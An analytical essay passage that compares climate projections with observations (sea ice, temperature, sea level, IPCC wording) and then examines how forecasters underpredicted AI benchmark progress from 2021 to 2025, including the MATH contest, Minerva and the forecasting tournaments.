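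This is stronger evidence of a fault in the models than the 2007 trends were. A model run can lose ice quickly by chance, but in these models that seems to require extra global warming, and the real Arctic lost ice quickly without it. But ice loss is only roughly proportional to warming, and sparse temperature measurements near the poles may have led scientists to underestimate the real warming. The period also ended in 2013, just after the record low of 2012. Since then the world has warmed quickly while September ice has barely declined, so a later end date should make the mismatch smaller.

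The sixth phase, CMIP6, brought the models closer to the observations but did not remove the problem. Notz, Dörr and colleagues (2020), in *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6*, looked at how much September ice the models lose for each tonne of carbon dioxide and for each degree of warming. They counted a model as plausible if it was close enough to the observations for internal variability and measurement error to explain the difference. (They measured the area of the ice itself, which excludes the open water in partly frozen cells.)

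For 1979 to 2014, 28 of 40 models simulated a plausible amount of ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide. Ten simulated more loss than was observed, compared with three of 40 in CMIP5. But only 11 of the 40 simulated a plausible amount of ice loss per degree of warming, compared with nine in CMIP5 and none in CMIP3, and the average model still simulated too little. Models with realistic ice loss again tended to warm too much, although 13 of the 40 produced plausible values for both ice and temperature.

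Notz and colleagues could not tell how much of the progress came from better physics, because modellers had also revised the historical inputs. The warming effect of ozone, for example, was about 80% higher than in CMIP5. In most of the new simulations, the Arctic was practically ice-free (less than one million square kilometres of ice) in at least one September before 2050.

### The pause in September

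By the time those simulations came out, the ice was declining more slowly. England, Polvani and colleagues report in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (2025) that September extent shrank by only about 300,000 square kilometres a decade between 2005 and 2024. That trend is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and four to five times slower than in the fastest 20 years, from 1993 to 2012. The slowdown appears in every month of the year. Ice volume, which accounts for thickness, has also been almost flat since 2010, according to a reconstruction.

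England and colleagues then searched large sets of CMIP5 and CMIP6 runs for similar pauses. On average across the models, nearly 20% of runs lost less ice over those years than the real Arctic did. The share ranged from zero to about 40% by model. The two models that never produced such a pause both warm unusually strongly in response to greenhouse gases.

To see whether the pause was forced, the team averaged each model's runs separately. In more than 85% of cases, the resulting forced ice loss was larger than the observed loss, so internal variability had probably offset part of the melting. Before the pause, it had probably sped up the melting. England and colleagues cite several studies that found it at least as important as human influence in the steep decline of the 2000s.

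The pause in ice loss has competing explanations. Smoke from growing forest fires in the far north may have cooled the Arctic. Most simulations leave out the increase in smoke, though, and two models gave apparently opposite results for its effect. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, argues that further loss is harder because the ice that survives until September now lies mostly north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunlight is short. If this explains much of the pause, the forced decline itself has slowed and the pause is not all luck. About half of the models show a modest slowing of the forced loss, and about half show it speeding up.

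The models don't project that the pause will last indefinitely. In nearly half of the runs that had a pause, it continued for another five years, and in a quarter it continued for another ten. Ice in these runs tended to shrink faster than usual in the years just after the pause.

The pause especially undermined the boldest predictions. After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, some scientists predicted that the Arctic would have its first ice-free summer before 2020, but no summer has come close. England and colleagues cite papers by Maslowski and colleagues (2012) and by Wadhams (2016), and say such predictions look "overly alarmist" in hindsight. If internal variability caused roughly half of the rapid decline in the 2000s, extending the trend meant assuming that variability would keep adding to the ice loss. These forecasts overestimated the loss, while the multi-model means of the same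 period had underestimated it.

### The winters of 2025 and 2026

Arctic winter sea ice has since resumed its decline. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, looked separately at the growth months (November to January) and the peak months (February and March). In the winter ending in 2025, average extent fell to record lows in both periods, by 5.5 and 5.8 percentage points of its long-term average respectively. These were the largest one-year drops in the satellite record for those seasons. The following winter, average extent hit another record low in the growth months, at 11.3 million square kilometres, and was the second lowest on record in the peak months.

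Those two winters made the 20-year decline statistically significant again. Chan and colleagues compared the 2025 drop with CMIP6 runs at a similar level of Arctic warming. The drop at the peak was more extreme than in 95% of simulated cases but within the full range. In simulations with a similar drop, winter ice usually stayed low afterwards. They conclude that the winter slowdown was temporary, and 30-year trends had shown a decline throughout. But only 13 simulated events resembled the drop at the peak, which is a small sample for a prediction.

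The pause in September sea ice decline continued in 2026. *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), puts that year's minimum at 4.60 million square kilometres on 12 September, tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 and more than four times the threshold for an ice-free ocean. NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026) reports that the summer was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean while global temperatures were at or near record highs.

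The trend is level, but the ice has not recovered. The 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years, and Thoman puts the typical minimum 34% below its early-1980s average. Walt Meier, an NSIDC scientist who worked on both of Stroeve's papers, says "We've plateaued, but we're still low" in Alaska Native News' *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026), a reprint of a NASA release. In the same release, NASA's Linette Boisvert says that more cloud cover over the past decade has kept sunlight from speeding up the melt.

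### From a model error to a human bias

Whether the models look too cautious depends heavily on the years chosen. From 1979 to 2011, six of 56 model runs lost ice faster than the real Arctic, which puts the observed loss at about the 89th percentile of the simulations. From 2005 to 2024, the observed loss was at roughly the 20th percentile, slower than in most runs. Neither result is extreme, and percentiles taken from a spread of model runs are only rough.

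Researchers also tend to notice a trend after it has become striking. The 2007 study followed several years of very low ice, so Stroeve and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2001 as the final year. From 1953 to 2001, the observed decline was 6.9% a decade and the multi-model mean was 2.2%, so the gap did not depend on the last few years. It could still have depended on the unusual winds of the early 1990s. England and colleagues similarly chose a period in which they could already see a pause. A model is more likely to produce a pause in some 20-year period than in exactly those years.

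The Arctic's actual history is only one of many that the same greenhouse gases could have produced. Notz and colleagues point out that no individual simulation should therefore be expected to match the observations exactly. The same is true of the average of all the simulations. If internal variability is as large as the models indicate, even a perfect model's average would be well above or below the observed amount of ice for decades at a time. Studying more periods helps little because the periods overlap, as they did in the sea-level comparisons.

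The best remaining evidence of an error in one direction is that most models simulate too little ice loss per degree of warming, a problem that has persisted through three generations of models. Ice loss per degree also depends less on how fast a particular run warmed.

Even so, the error came from models, which calculate melting from equations for sunlight, wind, water and ice. If those equations represent thin ice badly, the simulated ice may melt too slowly regardless of how the modelers feel about alarming results. The mismatch therefore supports the least-drama claim about scientists only if their choices helped cause it.

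Modellers could have introduced a conservative bias when tuning their models, because tuning involves deciding which results look wrong. Someone wary of dramatic results might accept a run in which the ice persists but search for a programming error in one where it disappears by 2016. The people who write assessments could introduce a bias later, by presenting the multi-model mean as the expected outcome without mentioning that the ice was already well below it. But the sea-ice comparisons did not examine how anyone made these decisions, so they provide no direct evidence of such a bias.

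They do contain some indirect evidence against it. When Rosenblum and Eisenman corrected the CMIP5 runs for excess warming, the average simulated ice loss fell by more than 35%, so the runs had typically warmed a good deal faster than the real world. Global temperature is probably the most closely watched result of any climate model. Modellers who were afraid of sounding alarmist would have had at least as much reason to keep it low as to limit the loss of sea ice.

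Stroeve and colleagues published the mismatch between projected and observed ice loss in the same year as the IPCC report, under the subtitle "Faster than forecast". They called the models "too conservative", meaning that the simulated ice responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Showing that the modellers themselves were too cautious would require evidence from their tuning records that they rejected runs with too much melting more readily than equally unrealistic runs with too little.

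## Do other climate projections also run low?

Most other climate projections have not run low. Projections of global temperature have been too high about as often as too low, and the IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection was close to the observed rise. Apart from Arctic ice, the clearest underestimate is of ice loss from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets.

### Global temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including those of the first three IPCC reports. It compared each one with the warming observed after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between them included zero.

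Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, including all three from the IPCC. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. For the 2001 report, consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, because natural ups and downs in temperature can hide a large error over only 16 years.

Some of the misses came from wrong assumptions about emissions, not from wrong physics. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers:

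implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. If a model has the physics right, this figure should match the real world's even if actual emissions differed from those the model assumed.

The best-known projection is the one NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His "most plausible" scenario had 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Adjusting for the faster forcing (1.54 / 1.27) leaves about 21% too much warming, which is within the uncertainty.

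With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. Two of the others projected too much warming for their forcing and one too little. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. One of the four team members, Gavin Schmidt, had criticized the least-drama claim, but the team published its data and code for anyone to check. The projections' lack of independence is a better reason for caution, since three of the 17 are scenarios from Hansen's one model.

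### The heat since 2023

The temperature forecasts that scientists published at the start of 2023 were notably low, but those for 2024 were less so, and those for 2025 were about right. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, puts 2025 at about 1.44°C above pre-industrial levels, effectively tied with 2023 and behind only 2024. Berkeley Earth, which compiles one of the main temperature records, estimated a less than 1% chance that greenhouse gases and natural variation alone would produce three years this warm. Cuts in sulphur pollution, which cools the planet, probably contributed to the warmth, as did a strong El Niño (a warm phase of the tropical Pacific) and a peak in the Sun's activity.

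Longer-range projections were more accurate. Observed temperatures had been slightly below the CMIP6 model average for about two decades, but were slightly above it in 2024 and almost exactly on it in 2025. Temperatures in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all above the central projection in the IPCC's 2021 report, though generally within its range.

The IPCC's central line is lower than the model average because some CMIP6 models, known as "hot models", have an unrealistically high climate sensitivity and reproduce past temperatures poorly. In earlier reports the IPCC averaged the models, but in 2021 it in effect gave more weight to those that performed well. Wariness of dramatic projections could explain this change, but so could checking the models against past temperatures.

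Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun from five temperature records. The evidence that warming had sped up fell short of 95% confidence in the raw data but passed 98% in all five adjusted records. The estimate of the current rate depends on the curve fitted to the data: a line with one bend, in 2013 or 2014, gives 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade, and a smooth curve gives 0.25 to 0.29°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates that human-caused warming is rising by about 0.27°C a decade, which is within the lower range. In March 2026, contributors to RealClimate wrote more cautiously of "some evidence for acceleration".

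Even so, Foster and Rahmstorf say that warming, though faster than its earlier trend, is within the range of the models, which had led scientists to expect some acceleration. Another hot year would not by itself show that the projections are too low. Averaging the model runs smooths out El Niños, so real temperatures should exceed the average in some El Niño years even if the models are right. In the July 2026 edition of *State of the climate*, Hausfather gave 2026 a 35% chance of setting a record, up from 19% in April, almost entirely because a strong El Niño was developing.

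### Sea level and errors that cancel

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9. Torbjörn Törnqvist, a geologist at Tulane University, and his colleagues published this comparison in 2025. In Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Törnqvist says they were "quite amazed how good those early projections were".

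The IPCC had nevertheless underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so its estimates of the other contributions must together have been roughly 1 centimetre too high. According to *Sea levels are rising as predicted* (2025), a news account of the study, the IPCC had treated the ice sheets' share as negligible and slightly overestimated how much warming seawater would expand. It had also overlooked pumped groundwater that ends up in the ocean, which lowered the total.

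A projection that is right only because its errors cancel deserves less trust than its total suggests, because nothing keeps those errors growing at the same pace. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances since 1960* (2026) attributes 17% of the rise between 1993 and 2023 to Greenland and 13% to Antarctica. If the ice sheets lose ice faster, a small overestimate of how much seawater expands will no longer make up for leaving out their contribution.

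Errors also cancelled in several climate models of the 1970s. Their makers assumed that the air responds to greenhouse gases at once, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, so the models warmed too much for a given forcing. But they included only one driver, carbon dioxide, and without the other greenhouse gases the forcing grew too slowly. Hausfather and colleagues found that four of these models still projected the temperature about right.

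These omissions caused errors in both directions, which fits Schmidt's view that scientists leave out what they can't yet calculate. Ignoring the ocean made the projections too high, while ignoring ice sheets, groundwater and the other gases made them too low.

Outside the Arctic, the ice sheets are still the best evidence for the least-drama claim, because the IPCC left out their faster flow again in 2007, when observers could already see it. But it is not clear that newer projections have this fault. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, finds that the two agree well across 96% of the ocean's area. The regional projections tended to be too high for the part of sea-level change that comes from water added to the ocean, mainly from ice on land.

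### Antarctic sea ice

Models simulated Antarctic sea ice shrinking as the world warmed, but it held steady or grew slightly from the start of the satellite record until the mid-2010s. It then fell sharply and has stayed low. Hausfather reports that its 2025 summer minimum was the third lowest on record. In *Emerging evidence of abrupt changes in the Antarctic environment*, Abram, Purich and colleagues include the ice among several Antarctic systems in which abrupt changes are developing.

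For more than three decades, the models overstated the loss of Antarctic sea ice, while most of them understated the loss in the Arctic. The same modelling groups produced both errors, often with the same model. If they had been tuning away alarming results, they would probably have removed the simulated Antarctic decline, which did not appear in satellite observations. The sudden fall in Antarctic sea ice has since narrowed the gap between models and observations there, much as the pause in Arctic melting narrowed the gap in the north.

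### Cautious words

The IPCC could also play down its findings through wording. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019) counted the standard phrases for certainty in the physical-science part of the IPCC's fifth report (2013). These phrases come from two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Likelihood gives a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%.

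Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found 3,191 such phrases. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood ratings were "likely" or "unlikely". The average hardly differed between the summary and the chapters, and the most certain and least certain categories never made up more than 8%. They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how firmly scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

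The count shows that the IPCC expressed modest certainty, but not that it predicted too little. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues did not check how often "likely" findings proved true, which would be necessary to show that the wording was too cautious. The IPCC was underconfident if 95% of those findings proved true, but it chose the right word if 70% did.

The rules for using the phrases also lower the average. IPCC authors may state findings with overwhelming evidence as plain facts, without a certainty phrase, so the count often omits the most certain findings. The IPCC also encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great harm. In the 2013 report, for example, they called a climate sensitivity above six degrees "very unlikely", with medium confidence. These descriptions add low ratings to the count, so a report that covered more such outcomes could look more conservative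 by this measure.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise that these rules and the complexity of the climate play a part. They also suspect "seepage", in which attacks by contrarians make scientists more guarded, and say it is perhaps the main reason the IPCC errs towards less drama. They rely on Brysse and colleagues for that tendency, so their paper is not an independent source for it. They also mention an error in the other direction. In its 2007 report, the IPCC called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035, when the intended date was about three centuries later.

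Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the summaries. They had large language models compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports and ten American and British news outlets. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the technical summaries behind them, and newspapers leaned further, though both stayed within the scientific ranges. The summary writers did this mainly by stressing the larger numbers in a range, and less by playing down uncertainty. This agrees with the earlier count, in which the summary was about as uncertain as the chapters. The technical reports could still be too mild, but the final line-by-line approval by governments doesn't seem to make the summaries milder.

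### Attention to high warming

An assessment can also mislead through which outcomes it discusses most. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) searched the IPCC's fifth round of reports and later special reports for every temperature written in the form "3°C". They compared each temperature's share of mentions with its probability, as estimated in 2015 by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. If carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more has a probability of about two-thirds, but these temperatures made up just over 10% of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more has a probability of 10% but made up less than 1% of mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

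The size of the gap depends on the concentration. Jehn and colleagues expected 550 parts per million if governments carried out the policies they had announced. They report that mentions and probabilities roughly match at that level if the special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested, is excluded. The neglect is severe only if emissions go well beyond announced policies, or if the IPCC should give dangerous outcomes more space than their probability alone would justify. There is a good argument for giving them more space, since damage grows faster than temperature.

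A follow-up paper, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), searched the IPCC's reports back to the first. The first four rounds gave about equal space to temperatures above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2°C. The special report explains little of this shift, because leaving it out lowers 1.5°C's share of mentions only from 49% to 45%.

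The team also checked samples by hand. About 70 to 90% of the mentions of temperatures up to 4°C concerned global warming, compared with 10 to 40% for higher temperatures. The rest referred to other things, such as local warming or climate sensitivity. High global warming therefore receives even less attention than the raw count suggests.

When Jehn and colleagues posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that most studies of climate impacts use RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions pathway that leads to about 4.3°C of warming. The commenter argued that searching for "RCP8.5" instead of degrees would therefore turn up plenty of research on a very hot world. The team replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10% between the last two rounds, but that the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much larger. Both sides thought the main cause was the 2015 Paris Agreement,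 with its targets of 1.5 and 2°C. The shift is therefore weak evidence of reticence among scientists, because they were answering the question governments had asked.

### How later IPCC reports treat the high end

By its 2013 report, the IPCC could include rapid changes in ice flow in its sea-level projections, according to a summary from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. In 2021, its main projection for a fairly high emissions path was a rise of 0.68 metres by 2100, with a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90 metres, according to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*. The IPCC also gave a figure of 1.61 metres for very high emissions and ice-sheet processes that scientists understand poorly.

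The IPCC draws that second case as a separate dashed curve and says that such processes "cannot be ruled out". The 1.61 metres is the 83rd percentile of one set of projections, not a level that the sea has a 17% chance of exceeding. Still, the dangerous case now appears on the graph as well as in the caveats, which is close to what critics of the 2007 report had asked for.

Jehn and colleagues note that the IPCC narrowed its "very likely" range for climate sensitivity from 1–6°C in its fifth report to 2–5°C in its sixth. If the IPCC had only wanted to sound less alarming, it would have had no reason to raise the lower bound.

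More recently, the IPCC has moved away from its most extreme warming scenario. A scenario can become implausible without any error in the projection based on it, but President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, by the American media watchdog Media Matters. Jehn and colleagues had already called the highest pathway unlikely in 2022, because of stronger policies and falling renewable energy costs. Earlier forecasters underestimated how fast clean energy would become cheaper, which would have led them to expect too much warming.

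In the table, "low" means that scientists projected less change than occurred, and "high" means that they projected more.

| Quantity | Direction of miss | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, projections of 1970–2001 | Mixed: 4 of 17 high, 3 low, 10 consistent | Often wrong assumptions about emissions and other drivers |
| Global temperature in 2023–25, against the IPCC's 2021 central projection | Low, but generally within the range | El Niño, less sulphur pollution and an active Sun |
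| Warming in some CMIP6 models | High | Climate sensitivity set too high by the model physics |
| Total sea-level rise, 1996 projection | Slightly low | Errors in the parts largely cancelled |
| Ice sheets' share of that rise | Low | Ice flow treated as negligible |
| Arctic September ice | Low until about 2012; high for 2005–2024 | Too little ice loss per degree, plus internal variability |
| Antarctic sea ice | High until the mid-2010s; the gap has since narrowed | Unsettled |
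| Melting of Himalayan glaciers, 2007 report | High | A wrong date that reviewers missed |

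## How far did forecasters underpredict AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2024?

Forecasters underpredicted progress most in mathematics. In 2021 they expected AI systems to solve about 13% of a set of competition problems by the following summer, but the best system solved 50%. Their forecasts for tests of knowledge and reading were also too low, but by less. Experts had given some of those results a reasonable chance. These forecasts all stated probabilities, and most had short deadlines, so their errors are easier to measure than those of most climate projections.

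### The 2021 contest

The contest that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned on Hypermind took forecasts from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in video clips, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the system.

The MATH benchmark looked far too hard for AI. Its problems come from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Computer science students scored between 40 and 90% on them, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, while the best AI system scored 6.9%. The team that built the benchmark had found accuracy "increasing very slowly with model size" and thought that substantial progress would take better algorithms, not just bigger models. At least one person told them the dataset was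 pointless because AI had no chance at it.

The forecasters' median predictions for accuracy on MATH were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought these forecasts were bold. He wrote at the time that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

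The result for June 2022was 50.3%. After one year, AI had almost reached the score that forecasters expected after four. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results were above the 95th percentile of the forecasts, the top of the 90% range. The result on the video benchmark was slightly above its median forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and the result on the altered-image benchmark was somewhat below its median.

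Percentage points exaggerate the difference between the two big misses. The MATH score rose by 43.4 points, about 7.5 times the 5.8 points forecasters expected. But a point is harder to gain near the bottom of the scale than in the middle. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd admits he overlooked something similar in his own later forecasts. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

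Log-odds are one way to allow for this, at both ends of the scale. If *p* is the share of questions a system gets right, its log-odds are

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

On MATH, the forecasters expected the log-odds to rise by 0.67, but they rose by 2.61, nearly four times as much. On MMLU, starting from GPT-3's score of 44%, the forecasters expected a rise of 0.53, and the actual rise was 0.97, a little under twice as much. The MATH forecast was still much worse than the MMLU forecast, but about half of the apparent size of its error came from the choice of scale.

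### Minerva

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that Google released on 30 June 2022, the day the MATH question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's general language model. They used versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained these on 38.5 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas, which they cleaned without losing the mathematical notation.

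During the test, the model saw four worked examples, then wrote out its own solution step by step without a calculator. The largest version attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers took its most common final answer. This majority voting helps because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The researchers marked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct.

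The largest version of PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. The extra training raised that to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1% on a single attempt, more than the largest PaLM, which was about sixty times its size. With voting, it scored 25.4%, twice the median forecast. The MATH team had therefore been right that bigger models would not be enough. The forecasters misjudged how soon the other improvements would come. In 2022, some months after the contest stopped taking forecasts, researchers published both majority voting and the style of step-by-step prompting that Minerva used.

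The size of the miss also depended partly on timing. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best published score before Minerva's. If Google had released Minerva a day or two later, the question would presumably have settled at about 7%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been too low the following year, since their median for June 2023 was 21%. But when the record moves in jumps, a single yearly result is weak evidence about bias.

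A benchmark's record score can also lag behind what existing models can do. The 6.9% came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model, it scored 19.1%. It had already passed the forecast, but nobody had published its score. One reader of Steinhardt's review thought the forecasters should have allowed for this, because low scores are weak evidence that a benchmark is hard when few people have tried it. The reader cited LAMBADA, an older test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

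### Were the forecasters just bad?

Hypermind's forecasters had little financial incentive to work hard. For each benchmark, 60 to 70 people shared $5,000 across four yearly questions, or about $20 per person per question.

The platform had faults too. Its cap on the width of distributions may have worsened the miss on MMLU, but Eli Lifland's MATH forecast did not reach that cap. He would have given more weight to high scores with a more flexible curve, but he thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant in both this contest and a later tournament recalled that Hypermind plotted the current scores, and thought this probably anchored "ignorant forecasters downward".

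Another commenter wondered whether forecasts that nobody had updated since the year before had lowered Hypermind's predictions for 2023. The age of the forecasts is hardly a flaw in the 2022 results, because the contest asked everyone to predict at least nine months ahead.

A separate forecast also underestimated progress, even though it avoided most of these problems, including low pay and bad software. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that let them draw any distribution. Minerva's score of 50.3% in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be higher than that in 2026. Since the record cannot fall, they must have thought such a score was even less likely by June 2022, and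 probably much less likely.

AI researchers' expectations are harder to determine because very few of them wrote down their predictions. In 2022, Steinhardt concluded that the typical researcher would have been even further off than the contest's forecasters, because the forecasters had expected faster progress than he did, and he believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He had partly changed his mind a year later, after seeing how experts did in formal forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he points out that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, where people don't try very hard to be accurate.

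Two misses are a small sample. They involved different models, because Chinchilla, not Minerva, set the MMLU record. Chinchilla was a DeepMind model that did well by training on much more text for its size. But both models came out of the same period of rapid progress in language modelling. In the discussion under his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland warned against concluding too much from so few data points. He cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that had found weak evidence that forecasters overpredicted progress.

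### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger set of forecasts came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, and 89 were experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks under discussion. Participants made initial forecasts and then revised them through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are good at short-range forecasting tend to hold particular views about distant risks.

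By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI performance on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

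| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the figures for the three scores are the probabilities that forecasters gave to a result at least that high, the actual results fell between the 80th and 98th percentiles of the superforecasters' predictions and between about the 57th and 91st percentiles of the domain experts' predictions.

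The experts' record is not bad, and 43.5% for QuALITY is hardly a miss, but all four results came out on the high side of their forecasts. A forecaster with sound medians would see that one time in sixteen if the four questions were independent, and these were far from independent because better language models would raise all four results. This tournament alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that the experts leaned low.

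The evidence of underprediction is stronger for the superforecasters, mainly because of the Mathematical Olympiad. They gave AI about a 2.3% chance of winning gold by mid-2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%, which was also low. On MATH, the actual result fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast, which is no more extreme than where the Arctic ice loss of 1979 to 2011 fell among climate model runs.

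Minerva complicates the comparison because Google released it during the tournament's first stage. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, so they gave about a 5% chance to a score much better than the one Minerva had just reached or was about to reach. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva in time. Some participants may also have run short of time at that stage. By the later stages the superforecasters had learned of Minerva and raised their forecasts a good deal, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". The 9.3% in the table must reflect that revision, because the record had passed 55% well before 2024.

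So the first-stage figure partly measures who follows AI news, but it is also evidence about judgment. People who had not heard of Minerva were in the same position as the Hypermind forecasters a year earlier. They had two years of progress to allow for instead of one, and they made much the same mistake.

Specialists look better in the tournament than they did in Steinhardt's 2022 guess. The tournament's experts had volunteered to make numerical forecasts over several months, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. Across all resolved questions, most of which were unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

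### A Millennium problem by 2054

Surveys reach many more researchers than tournaments do. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish in AI, according to its *FAQ* on the method.

Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected several tasks to be years away, but language models could do them within months. Planned Obsolescence gives the examples of writing a high-school history essay and answering factual questions that anyone could look up. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey, followed by GPT-4.

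The December 2024 survey produced a larger miss. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. According to Todd, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, with a computer-checked proof, about 28 years earlier than the median researcher had expected. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have since fought over the company's conduct, a dispute described in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. AI has had other successes in mathematics too. That same month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Although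 they were protesting against how AI companies were treating their field, they wrote that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

The researchers' forecasts had not become more accurate between the two surveys, either. In the 2023 round, their estimate for the same kind of problem was 27 years, as VentureBeat reported in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That put the expected date at about 2050, four years later than in the previous survey, though the samples differed and a shift that small in so uncertain an estimate may mean nothing. For proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, the 2023 estimate was 22 years.

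A median of 2054 is compatible with very different views about 2026. One researcher might have thought there was a 15% chance of a solution within two years and a 40% chance that it would take until the next century. Another might have thought anything before 2040 almost impossible. An early solution would mildly surprise the first researcher but show that the second was badly wrong. Survey respondents, unlike tournament forecasters, also gain nothing by being right, so some may have answered without much thought.

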